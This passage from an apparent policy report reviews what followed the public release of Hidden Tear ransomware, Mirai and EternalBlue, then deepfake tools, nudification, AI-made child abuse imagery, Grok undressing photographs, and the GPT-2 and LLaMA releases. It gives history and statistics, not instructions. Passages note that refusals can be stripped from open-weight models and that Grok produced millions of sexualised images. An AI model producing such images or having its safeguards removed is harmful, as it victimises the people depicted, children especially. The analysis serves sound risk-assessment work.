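Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, disputes that in *Why Open Source Ransomware is Such a Problem* (2016). He had never seen ransomware on sale for less than a few thousand dollars before the first open-source version appeared, so free code let in people who could neither afford ransomware nor write it. He had seen people who couldn't program set it up easily, though they would have been lost with Metasploit. He had also once collected leaked malware on his blog, reasoning that criminals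 already had it. Links to the collection then spread on beginners' forums, because many beginners had not known where to find the originals. This is one person's experience, but it counts against a position he used to hold.

The first criminal version, Linux.Encoder, appeared in early November 2015, less than three months after the release. Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs* reports that early the next year a Kaspersky researcher found 24 more samples in the company's malware collection. By December 2016 Hutchins could list 21 named strains built on Sen's code. Paganini (2018), in *Decrypting HiddenTear Ransomware for free with HT Brute Forcer*, lists 81. The two lists share only three names, so together they contain about 100.

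In *Dual-Use Research In Ransomware Attacks*, Genç and Lenzini analyzed 21 file-encrypting programs and found that nine contained code copied from public sources, at least six of them from Hidden Tear. They looked only at programs written for .NET, the Microsoft platform that Hidden Tear uses, so Hidden Tear's share of all ransomware was surely lower. They also quote a McAfee researcher who said that almost 30 percent of the new ransomware his company discovered in June 2017 used Hidden Tear code.

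But the number of strains mostly reflects how many people edited the code. The Kaspersky researcher rarely saw his samples in real attacks and judged the number of victims to be low. Even Hutchins, a harsh critic of the release, put the damage from Sen's code only in the tens of thousands. Some strains were closer to pranks, such as one described in Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* that demanded no money and would release the files only if the victim reached a certain score in a video game.

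### Did the safeguard hold?

The weakness in Sen's code let a surprising number of victims recover their files. The security company Bitdefender broke all three versions of Linux.Encoder. In December 2018, three years after Sen had publicly explained the weakness, a free tool could still unlock the 81 strains on Paganini's list. Many people who copied his code evidently never understood it well enough to fix it.

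Other criminals did repair the code. The security researcher Yonathan Klijnsma had pointed out that criminals could learn from Sen's explanation exactly what to change. A 2017 edition of Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* describes a strain called May that kept much of Hidden Tear's encryption but generated its keys differently. Some strains also destroyed files because their makers had carelessly left the placeholder address example.com in the code. The program sent the keys nowhere, so no payment could have brought the files back.

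The most instructive failure involved EDA2, a second teaching program by Sen. This time he had hidden a back door in the criminals' control panel so that he could recover victims' keys. In January 2016 a gang used EDA2 to build ransomware called Magic and ran the panel on a free hosting service. Somebody complained and the host took the panel down, which cut Sen off from the keys. He had not foreseen that a well-meant complaint could disable his safeguard. As Tripwire recounts, the gang then offered to help its victims for free if Sen deleted his projects and paid three bitcoins. He withdrew both programs, and the gang gave decryption details to the victims who asked.

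Maxim Zaitsev tried to fix the weakness in Sen's approach when he published CryptoTrooper, ransomware for Linux. He kept the source code of its flawed encryption component secret so that amateurs couldn't repair it. He too withdrew his program after criticism, but other people had already copied it. Genç and Lenzini also found clones of Hidden Tear on GitHub, some of them improved, long after Sen had abandoned it. People with enough skill can remove a safeguard from published code, and the same is true of the refusals trained into an open-weight model.

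### Mirai

Three young American criminals wrote Mirai, a program that searched the Internet for cameras, video recorders and routers that still had their factory passwords. It turned those devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one operator could order to flood a website with traffic until it stopped responding.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, measured the botnet from its first day by monitoring 4.7 million unused Internet addresses. A quirk in how Mirai wrote its probes made them recognisable there. Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 65,000 devices in 20 hours. By September the botnet had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. That month it attacked the French hosting company OVH and then the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. The attack on Krebs's site reached 623 gigabits per second, the largest the site had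 recorded.

Paras Jha, who co-wrote Mirai, posted its code on a criminal forum on 30 September. The next day, Krebs predicted in KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that the release would almost certainly lead to a flood of attacks by new botnets.

He was right about the number of botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. They could not prove that each had a different operator, but the groups behaved like rivals and sometimes attacked each other's servers. By mid-October two newcomers had overtaken the original botnet. Between 27 September and the end of February, Mirai operators launched 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, about 100 a day. The researchers began recording attack commands only three days before the release, so it is unknown how much the daily number rose.

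The total number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for about two months after the release, probably because the new operators were competing for the same badly protected devices. In late November it briefly reached 600,000, after someone added an exploit for a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers lost service, soon patched its routers. By the end of February the total had fallen to about 100,000.

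### What Mirai's release added

The best-known Mirai attack came three weeks after the release, on 21 October 2016, when a botnet attacked Dyn, a company that translated website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became unreachable or unreliable for hours. The attackers had wanted to knock Sony's PlayStation network offline, and Dyn handled its addresses. One of them, a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* gives Sony's estimated loss as about $2.7 million in net revenue. No comparable figure exists for the other companies.

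The botnet behind the Dyn attack was the largest of the 33 by the researchers' measure, and they saw no sign that its operators had improved the code. The operators seem to have caused one of the most disruptive attacks of the decade with roughly the code Jha had posted.

Still, the release did not turn newcomers into attackers. The young man who pleaded guilty had been involved with botnets since about 2015. Another program, Bashlight, also exploited default passwords, and the company Level 3 estimated that Bashlight controlled nearly a million devices when Mirai's code came out. Without the release, the same people could have attacked PlayStation with Bashlight, though possibly with less force. Mirai's record attack on Krebs's site also came before the release.

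Mirai stayed in use after its creators lost interest in it because its code was public. They stopped running the original botnet that autumn, and *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* records that two of them went on to infect more than 100,000 devices for advertising fraud. Other criminals kept developing Mirai. Krebs reported in October 2025 that Aisuru, a botnet built on the leaked code, had produced an attack of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost 50 times as large as the one on his site in 2016.

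### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network, letting an intruder take control of a machine without any action by its owner. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it along with other NSA tools. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier.

| Event | Date in 2017 | Days after the patch | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft releases the patch | 14 March | 0 | – |
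| The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 14 April | 31 | 0 |
| WannaCry begins | 12 May | 59 | 28 |
| NotPetya begins | 27 June | 105 | 74 |

The security company Proofpoint found that criminals had already been using EternalBlue before these attacks to install software that secretly mined cryptocurrency. They had started by 2 May, 18 days after the leak, and hardly anyone noticed because the infected computers kept working.

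WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers because it spread from one to the next by itself. EternalBlue's contribution is unusually clear, because Symantec found that attackers had used an almost identical version in February, March and April that spread with stolen passwords instead and reached only a small number of organisations. The May outbreak would probably have been much worse if Hutchins, the critic of Hidden Tear, had not registered a web address he found in the code. WannaCry tried to contact that address first and shut down if it got an answer.

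NotPetya looked like ransomware, but it had no working way to restore files, so its purpose was destruction. The attackers planted it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It then spread through company networks using EternalBlue and another exploit from the same leak, along with passwords it took from the memory of infected machines. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya and North Korea for WannaCry.

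### The damage estimates

The usual estimate of the losses from WannaCry is $4 billion, from Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risk for insurers. Cyence published it within days of the attack, before most victims could have added up their losses. Britain's health department later put the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million, of which £72 million was IT work after the attack. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, so ransom payments would be a useless measure of the harm.

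The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The White House published no method for it. *Wired* also listed losses for individual companies, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the building-materials maker Saint-Gobain and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. These four total just under $2 billion, so most of the $10 billion consists of losses that nobody has itemised in public.

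Even the loss figures for individual companies changed over time. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers for the same attack. Its recovery was slow, and Tripwire (2017) reports that it was still having serious trouble on 1 August, five weeks after the attack.

The EternalBlue leak was also only partly responsible for NotPetya's damage. The attackers already had a way into Ukrainian companies through the accounting software, and could use stolen passwords to move around inside a network. EternalBlue made NotPetya faster and harder to contain, but no one has worked out by how much.

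### Why the patch did not prevent the attacks

Microsoft's patch for supported versions of Windows had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. Organisations in Kenna Security's data took almost that long, 53 days on average, to fix a flaw when the patch came before the exploit. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's IT body had warned hospitals to patch in March and April. The hospitals that WannaCry infected were running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems.

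NotPetya is the more worrying case because it came 46 days after WannaCry made news worldwide. Many companies had patched most of their computers by then, but NotPetya could take an administrator's password from a single unpatched machine and use it to log in to the patched ones. A company with 99 percent of its computers patched could still lose nearly all of them.

So knowing that a patch exists is little help in predicting how much harm a leak can do. A forecaster would want to know what share of machines will have the patch after a month, and whether unpatched machines can endanger patched ones. Organisations fared particularly badly in 2017. Their share of ransomware infections rose from 30 percent in 2016 to 42 percent in the first half of 2017, mainly because of WannaCry and NotPetya, according to Symantec's ransomware report for 2017 (Broadcom, 2017).

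### Most of the damage came from two attacks

If the usual estimates are right, WannaCry and NotPetya together caused about $14 billion in damage. All the strains of Hidden Tear combined had caused perhaps a hundred-thousandth of that by the end of 2016. Even if the estimates for both attacks are ten times too high, the two would still account for nearly all the documented damage in the group.

Average damage per misuse is a poor guide for forecasting here. If each of the 100 or so Hidden Tear strains, the 33 Mirai botnets, and the WannaCry and NotPetya worms counts as one misuse, the average is about $100 million, which is far too high for nearly all of them and far too low for the two worms. A forecaster has to estimate separately how likely a release is to lead to an extreme event, and three releases are too few to do that with any precision. One of the three led to damage in the billions,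 which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent.

The number of people who misused the code is also a poor guide to the harm. Critics of Hidden Tear worried that novices would use it, and many did, but they achieved little. By official accounts, the worst damage came from two states with capable hackers of their own, using an exploit that spread without further human effort. The number of people who wanted to attack probably limited the harm from SATAN, but that limit disappears when one attacker can reach hundreds of thousands of machines.

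### The record for Hidden Tear, Mirai and EternalBlue

1. What people feared: critics expected novices to use Hidden Tear for extortion, and Krebs expected a flood of new botnets from Mirai. For EternalBlue, the worry was that criminals would reach Windows users who had not installed the patch.
2. Whether it happened, and when: yes, in all three cases. The first criminal version of Hidden Tear took less than three months, the attack on Dyn three weeks, and the first known criminal use of EternalBlue no more than 18 days.
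3. Scale: Hidden Tear led to about 100 named strains with few victims, and Mirai to 33 botnets and more than 15,000 attacks in five months. WannaCry and NotPetya did perhaps $14 billion of damage, though both estimates are weak.
4. What the release added: Hidden Tear gave ransomware to people who could neither write nor buy it. Mirai's release multiplied the operators and kept the program alive, but did not enlarge the pool of vulnerable devices. EternalBlue turned WannaCry from a minor nuisance into a global one, and its share of NotPetya's damage is unknown.
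5. Misuse that the forecasters missed: the worst harm fell on bystanders. An attack on a games network took down Amazon and Twitter, and an attack on Ukraine stopped Maersk's ships from loading. Nobody seems to have predicted ransomware that was never meant to return the files.

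## Deepfake tools: political deception and sexual abuse

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Film-makers and satirists use the same software as abusers, and most of it has been free to download. As with Hidden Tear and Mirai, its developers soon lost control of who used it. People whose photographs are online have no defence equivalent to the patch that Windows users could install against EternalBlue.

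### How the tools became easier to use

In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. He trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on pictures of two people. The network learned to reduce a picture of either face to a short description of its pose and expression, and to redraw each person's face from such a description. To swap the faces, it described one person's face in each frame and redrew it as the other's. The method required hundreds or thousands of pictures, some programming and often days of computing, so the first targets were mostly celebrities.

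In January 2018, another Reddit user released FakeApp, a desktop program that let people use the method without writing code. DeepFaceLab followed the same year and gave better results. Its developers claimed that more than 95 percent of deepfake videos were made with it. Users of both programs still needed a lot of footage and patience.

DeepNude, released in June 2019, turned one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in under a minute. Its developer had already trained the network, so users only had to choose a picture. He withdrew it within days, after the news site Motherboard wrote about it, and said people were too likely to misuse it. By then others had copies, and some posted rebuilt versions online, so withdrawing it worked no better than withdrawing ARTEX did seven years later.

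Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from written descriptions, came out in August 2022. It was a general tool that artists and designers took up at once. On its own, it could depict only people who appeared often in its training data, but small add-on files removed that limit. Most of these files use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and stores a compact correction to it. If one part of the model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the correction can be the product of a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table, which means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

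Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that people were making add-ons for generating images of particular individuals from as few as 20 pictures, in about 15 minutes, on a good home computer. Anyone who downloads a finished add-on needs no pictures.

| Tool | Released | What the user had to do | Pictures of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping code | Late 2017 | Run code and train a network | Hundreds or thousands |
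| FakeApp, DeepFaceLab | 2018 | Train a network in a desktop program | Hundreds or thousands |
| DeepNude | June 2019 | Choose a photograph | One |
| Stable Diffusion with an add-on | August 2022 | Train an add-on or download one | About 20, or none |

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, tried to make it safer. It shipped the first version with a filter that users could switch off, and it removed most sexual images from the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. About two years later, Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 was still getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Seger and colleagues had predicted that malicious users would refuse a safer update, and many ordinary users evidently refused it too.

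### The fear of political deception

The most influential forecast came from two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, in *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security*, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2019. They imagined a convincing fake of a candidate released too close to a vote for anyone to disprove it in time. They also predicted a "liar's dividend", in which a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake because people know that video can be faked. Their article also covered sexual exploitation at length, but most of the public debate that followed was about elections.

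No such fake played a notable role in the 2020 US election. In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and said that AI amplifies it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* checked that fear against what happened in 2024. Sayash Kapoor, who also led the work on marginal risk, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to avoid government retribution, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis had used a clone of his own voice. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, leaving 35 attempts at political deception.

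For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by reusing old footage, were seven times as common as AI-made content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common.

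This is a marginal-risk argument, and a fairly strong one for 2024, but it has two weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases, though a separate German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133 cases. Their cost test also looks at one fake at a time, so it can't show what happens when someone makes thousands. Before 2024, they had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, because spreading a message is harder than making one. They make the same point about the alarms over the text generators GPT-2 and LLaMA.

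The case closest to Chesney and Citron's scenario occurred in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. The legally required media silence before polling was about to begin or had already begun, so rebuttals did not spread well. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, and the winning party had been campaigning strongly without it.

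The best-known American case was a robocall in January 2024 that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost one dollar. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the consultant who ordered it. PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the attack, which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle.

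*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for this restraint. It found that influencers and political consultants mostly make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden deception carries legal and reputational risks. If distribution is the main obstacle to deception, better tools will change little, but if reputation is, deception could rise quickly once voters and parties stop punishing it.

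### The 2026 midterms

Events in the United States since then suggest that reputation matters a good deal. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks campaign advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports at least 164 such ads and $80 million of spending by early September 2026. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, with 90 percent of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

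Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns had held back earlier because they feared their own supporters' reaction. He thinks Republicans moved first because their voters were more comfortable with AI. Capable video tools had been available to both parties for a couple of years.

Most of this money bought airtime. Some of the ads used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others did what Chesney and Citron feared. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed a synthetic version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech on God and gender that he never gave. More than 70 percent of the ads carried no disclosure of AI use. No federal rule requires one, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*,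 describe the state laws as a patchwork.

The distribution bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan describe does not constrain a Senate campaign, which pays for distribution anyway. Their other argument still applies, since a campaign could have hired an actor to play Talarico, though voters would have known that the actor was not him. Ridout warns that some voters may absorb a false claim even when they recognise the video as AI, and that others may stop believing anything. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has yet measured either for 2026. Dale Leal (2026) wrote in late October, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, that the electoral impact was still to be seen.

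The forecast of fabricated political footage came true about eight years later, when named campaigns with large budgets made such footage. There is no confirmed case of a hidden fake swinging an election, which was also forecast. We can learn little about open models from either outcome, because a campaign can buy the same videos from a commercial service.

### Sexual abuse came first

Sexual misuse of deepfakes began immediately, because the first tool was made for that purpose. Reddit banned the original deepfake forum in February 2018, when it had about 90,000 members, and the videos moved to dedicated websites.

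Deeptrace, a Dutch company that built detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, up from 7,964 the previous December. It classed 96 percent as non-consensual pornography, and every person in those videos was a woman. Pornography sites made these videos easy to find, so their true share may have been a little lower. The four largest sites had drawn more than 134 million views.

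In 2020 the same company, by then named Sensity, examined a bot on the messaging app Telegram that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. The bot used a version of the code from DeepNude, which its developer had withdrawn a year earlier. By the end of July, the bot's users had publicly shared images of at least 104,852 women. Most of the targets were private individuals, often women the users knew.

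Several people had predicted this. Samantha Cole of Motherboard reported on the Reddit videos in December 2017 and warned that ordinary women would be next. In April 2018 strangers circulated a pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub to punish her for her work. Citron described Ayyub's case to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019, but members had called the hearing to discuss elections and national security. The first federal law on deepfakes, passed that December, ordered reports on their use by foreign governments, though Virginia and California passed laws on sexual deepfakes that year.

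Political deepfakes probably drew more attention than sexual ones for several reasons. Politicians could easily imagine being targets, and a threat to democracy seemed larger than harm to one woman at a time. The sexual harm was also already happening, which made it a matter for police and website moderators, while forecasters look for harms that have not happened yet.

Stable Diffusion greatly increased the supply of deepfake tools. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 downloadable model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by December 2024. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened and three months after Stable Diffusion's release. Four-fifths were LoRA add-ons. In a separate hand-labelled sample, 96 percent of the variants depicting real people targeted women.

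Not all of those downloads were for making sexual images. Only 14.5 percent of the variants carried the tag "sexy", though uploaders had reason to hide their purpose because Civitai's rules forbid sexual depictions of real people. But one download can produce any number of pictures on a private computer, where nobody can count them. The label "celebrity" was also applied loosely, as one target had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, describes the same spread from celebrities to everyday people and attributes it to open-source tools and to users who make images for one another.

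A small group uploaded many of the "Celebrity" variants. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded any, one had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only a single variant. As with Mirai, far fewer people could build the tool than could use it.

### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, first saw AI-made examples in the spring of 2023, about eight months after Stable Diffusion's release. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024.

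That modest rise came entirely from videos. The charity found 3,443 of them in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Subtracting videos from the totals shows that still images fell by roughly a third, from about 7,000 to 4,586. Analysts placed 65 percent of the AI-made videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos.

The fall in still images did not last. In October 2026, the charity announced that it had found more AI-made images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Its counts depend on where its analysts look and how much material they can review, so a forecaster should rely more on the trend over several years than on any single annual change.

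AI-generated images are still a small share of child sexual abuse imagery, making up about 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images the Internet Watch Foundation recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. This share understates the harm in one respect, because offenders have trained models on photographs of known victims to make new images of children who have already been abused.

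Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. A British helpline received 397 reports in 2025, and 420 in the first half of 2026, in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Those figures include pictures altered without AI. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

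The liar's dividend also extends to child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes offenders who claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-made and that no real child was involved.

### Would closed models have done the same?

When Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added considerable risk in this area, they could assume that the large closed services filtered out such requests. That assumption failed in January 2026, when users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs that others had posted. Nobody outside xAI had the weights of Grok's image model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show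 children. The group counted people in revealing swimwear as well as nudity, so its total is not comparable with the IWF's, but a much stricter definition would still leave a very large number.

Grok did this faster than any open tool is known to have done, because it was built into a network with hundreds of millions of users, who only had to type a request. A closed model without adequate filters can therefore cause as much of this harm as an open one, and perhaps more in the short run.

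After two weeks of protest and the start of official investigations, X restricted the feature, first limiting it to paying users and then blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The restrictions were late and imperfect, but X was able to impose them, whereas Stability AI had no way to restrict the copies of version 1.5.

Openness seems to matter most when someone wants a model of a particular victim, or wants material that no large company would knowingly supply for long. Both require further training on private pictures, which a person can do freely with downloaded weights. Making a crude fake nude from a single photograph depends mainly on whether the service's operator filters such images, and many services that run open models don't.

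*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces, pages on which visitors can run a model on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face hosts general models such as GLM-5.3 as well as image tools. Of the requests the study monitored, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) adds that seven of the nine leading image-editing models complied when the researchers asked them to undress an AI-generated woman. Hugging Face could quickly add filters to these pages, since the models run on its machines.

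### The hosts and the law

Deepfakes did harm politicians, and for many of the women among them the harm was sexual. In June 2026 the news site Transformer found a Hugging Face user offering more than a dozen add-on files for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and sitting members of Congress. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* notes that Hugging Face's own policy forbids sexual content made without consent. One file on the site targeted Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has campaigned for laws against such images.

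Transformer had raised similar cases a year earlier. According to an update to its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face then removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Hosts can moderate effectively when they make the effort. Hawkins and colleagues identified no models on Civitai built to produce photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material.

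Lawmakers first targeted people who share sexual deepfakes, then platforms, and more recently the tools. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual sexual images, including AI-made ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. Britain has criminalised both creating and sharing them. Its government also introduced an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse material. By June 2026, Parliament had passed a ban on supplying nudification tools, but the ban was not yet in force.

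The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban also covers general-purpose tools. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and this duty would have applied to Grok.

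It is less clear how far the ban applies to open models. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited systems, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by publishing a nudification app for free. But the Act regulates AI systems, and it is debatable whether an add-on file that does nothing by itself counts as one. The Act also largely leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so making images at home is mainly a matter for national criminal law.

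The first results are poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but takedowns of Cobalt Strike servers took years of sustained work to have a visible effect, even with the backing of a single owner who wanted the copies gone.

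### The record for deepfake tools

| | Political deception | Sexual images of adults | Child abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people feared | A convincing fake would swing an election, and politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as fake. | Journalists and Citron warned in 2017–2019 that ordinary women would become targets. | It had little place in the debate of 2018 and 2019. |
| Whether it happened, and when | No confirmed case of a swung election. Campaigns ran fabricated footage of opponents widely in 2026, about eight years after the forecast. | Yes, from the first release. Add-on files for real people appeared three months after Stable Diffusion. | Yes. The IWF saw the first examples about eight months after Stable Diffusion. |
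| Scale | 35 deceptive political cases in one database for 2024, and $187 million spent on AI-made ads of all kinds in 2026. | 14.9 million downloads of "Celebrity" variants by December 2024, and about 3 million images from Grok in 11 days. | 8,029 images and videos in 2025, with AI making up about 1 percent of still images. |
| What open release added | Little. Cheap editing or a commercial service would have done. | A lot for models of a particular person, and less for undressing a photograph, which Grok did at greater speed. | Probably the most, since offenders can train a model on victims' pictures with no provider watching. |
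| Misuse that forecasters missed | Candidates put their own names to the fakes. | Pupils made them of classmates, and a major social network supplied the tool. | Offenders used the existence of AI images to dispute genuine evidence. |

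## GPT-2 and LLaMA: the first alarms over open language models

Sexual deepfakes had victims within weeks of the first tool, but for years after the first warnings about text generators, nobody documented a serious case of misuse. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so it can write an article, an email or a computer program one word at a time. In February 2019, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, set off the first public argument over releasing such a model.

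### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue with several paragraphs of passable prose, though longer passages tended to lose coherence. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam, phishing emails and abuse in bulk. People could already do all of this by hand, so the fear was mainly that GPT-2 would lower the cost and increase the volume. The company published a small version and withheld the full model.

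The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the AI educator Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with criticism, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls this a staged release, in which the developer uses the time between stages to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. In August OpenAI said that it planned to publish the largest version, but that misuse of the third or a finding by one of its research partners could change that plan. Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

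| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. This argument measures marginal risk against the previous release, so it has the weakness that Bengio and colleagues describe, which is that small increases can add up over successive releases. The last two steps together added 0.84 points, more than four times as much as the last step alone.

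*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's final report on the GPT-2 release, by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, describes how staff monitored online forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out, and the people discussing it seemed to lack the skill to try. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups would be harder to spot.

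To test what extremists could do with GPT-2, another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained it further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology, but OpenAI knew of no extremist group that had used GPT-2 this way.

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had watched for nine months, but had released only smaller versions in that time, so the finding is weak evidence about the model that had caused the alarm. By then, a substitute had been available for about ten weeks, because two graduate students from Brown University had released a model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

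Misuse would also have been hard to count. OpenAI built a detector that recognised GPT-2's text about 95 percent of the time, and said this was too low to rely on alone. If 100 of a forum's 10,000 posts were synthetic and the detector misjudged 5 percent of each kind, it would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts would have been written by people.

Researchers still disagreed about the value of GPT-2's gradual release. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had staged the release of a similar model, Grover. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes releases, and that OpenAI was creating one.

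### The LLaMA leak

Staging works only if the developer can keep the weights private between stages. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The weights of Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, also leaked. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied. Within days, someone posted a link on 4chan for downloading them through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another. Most accounts date the leak to early March, though OODA Loop puts it in late February.

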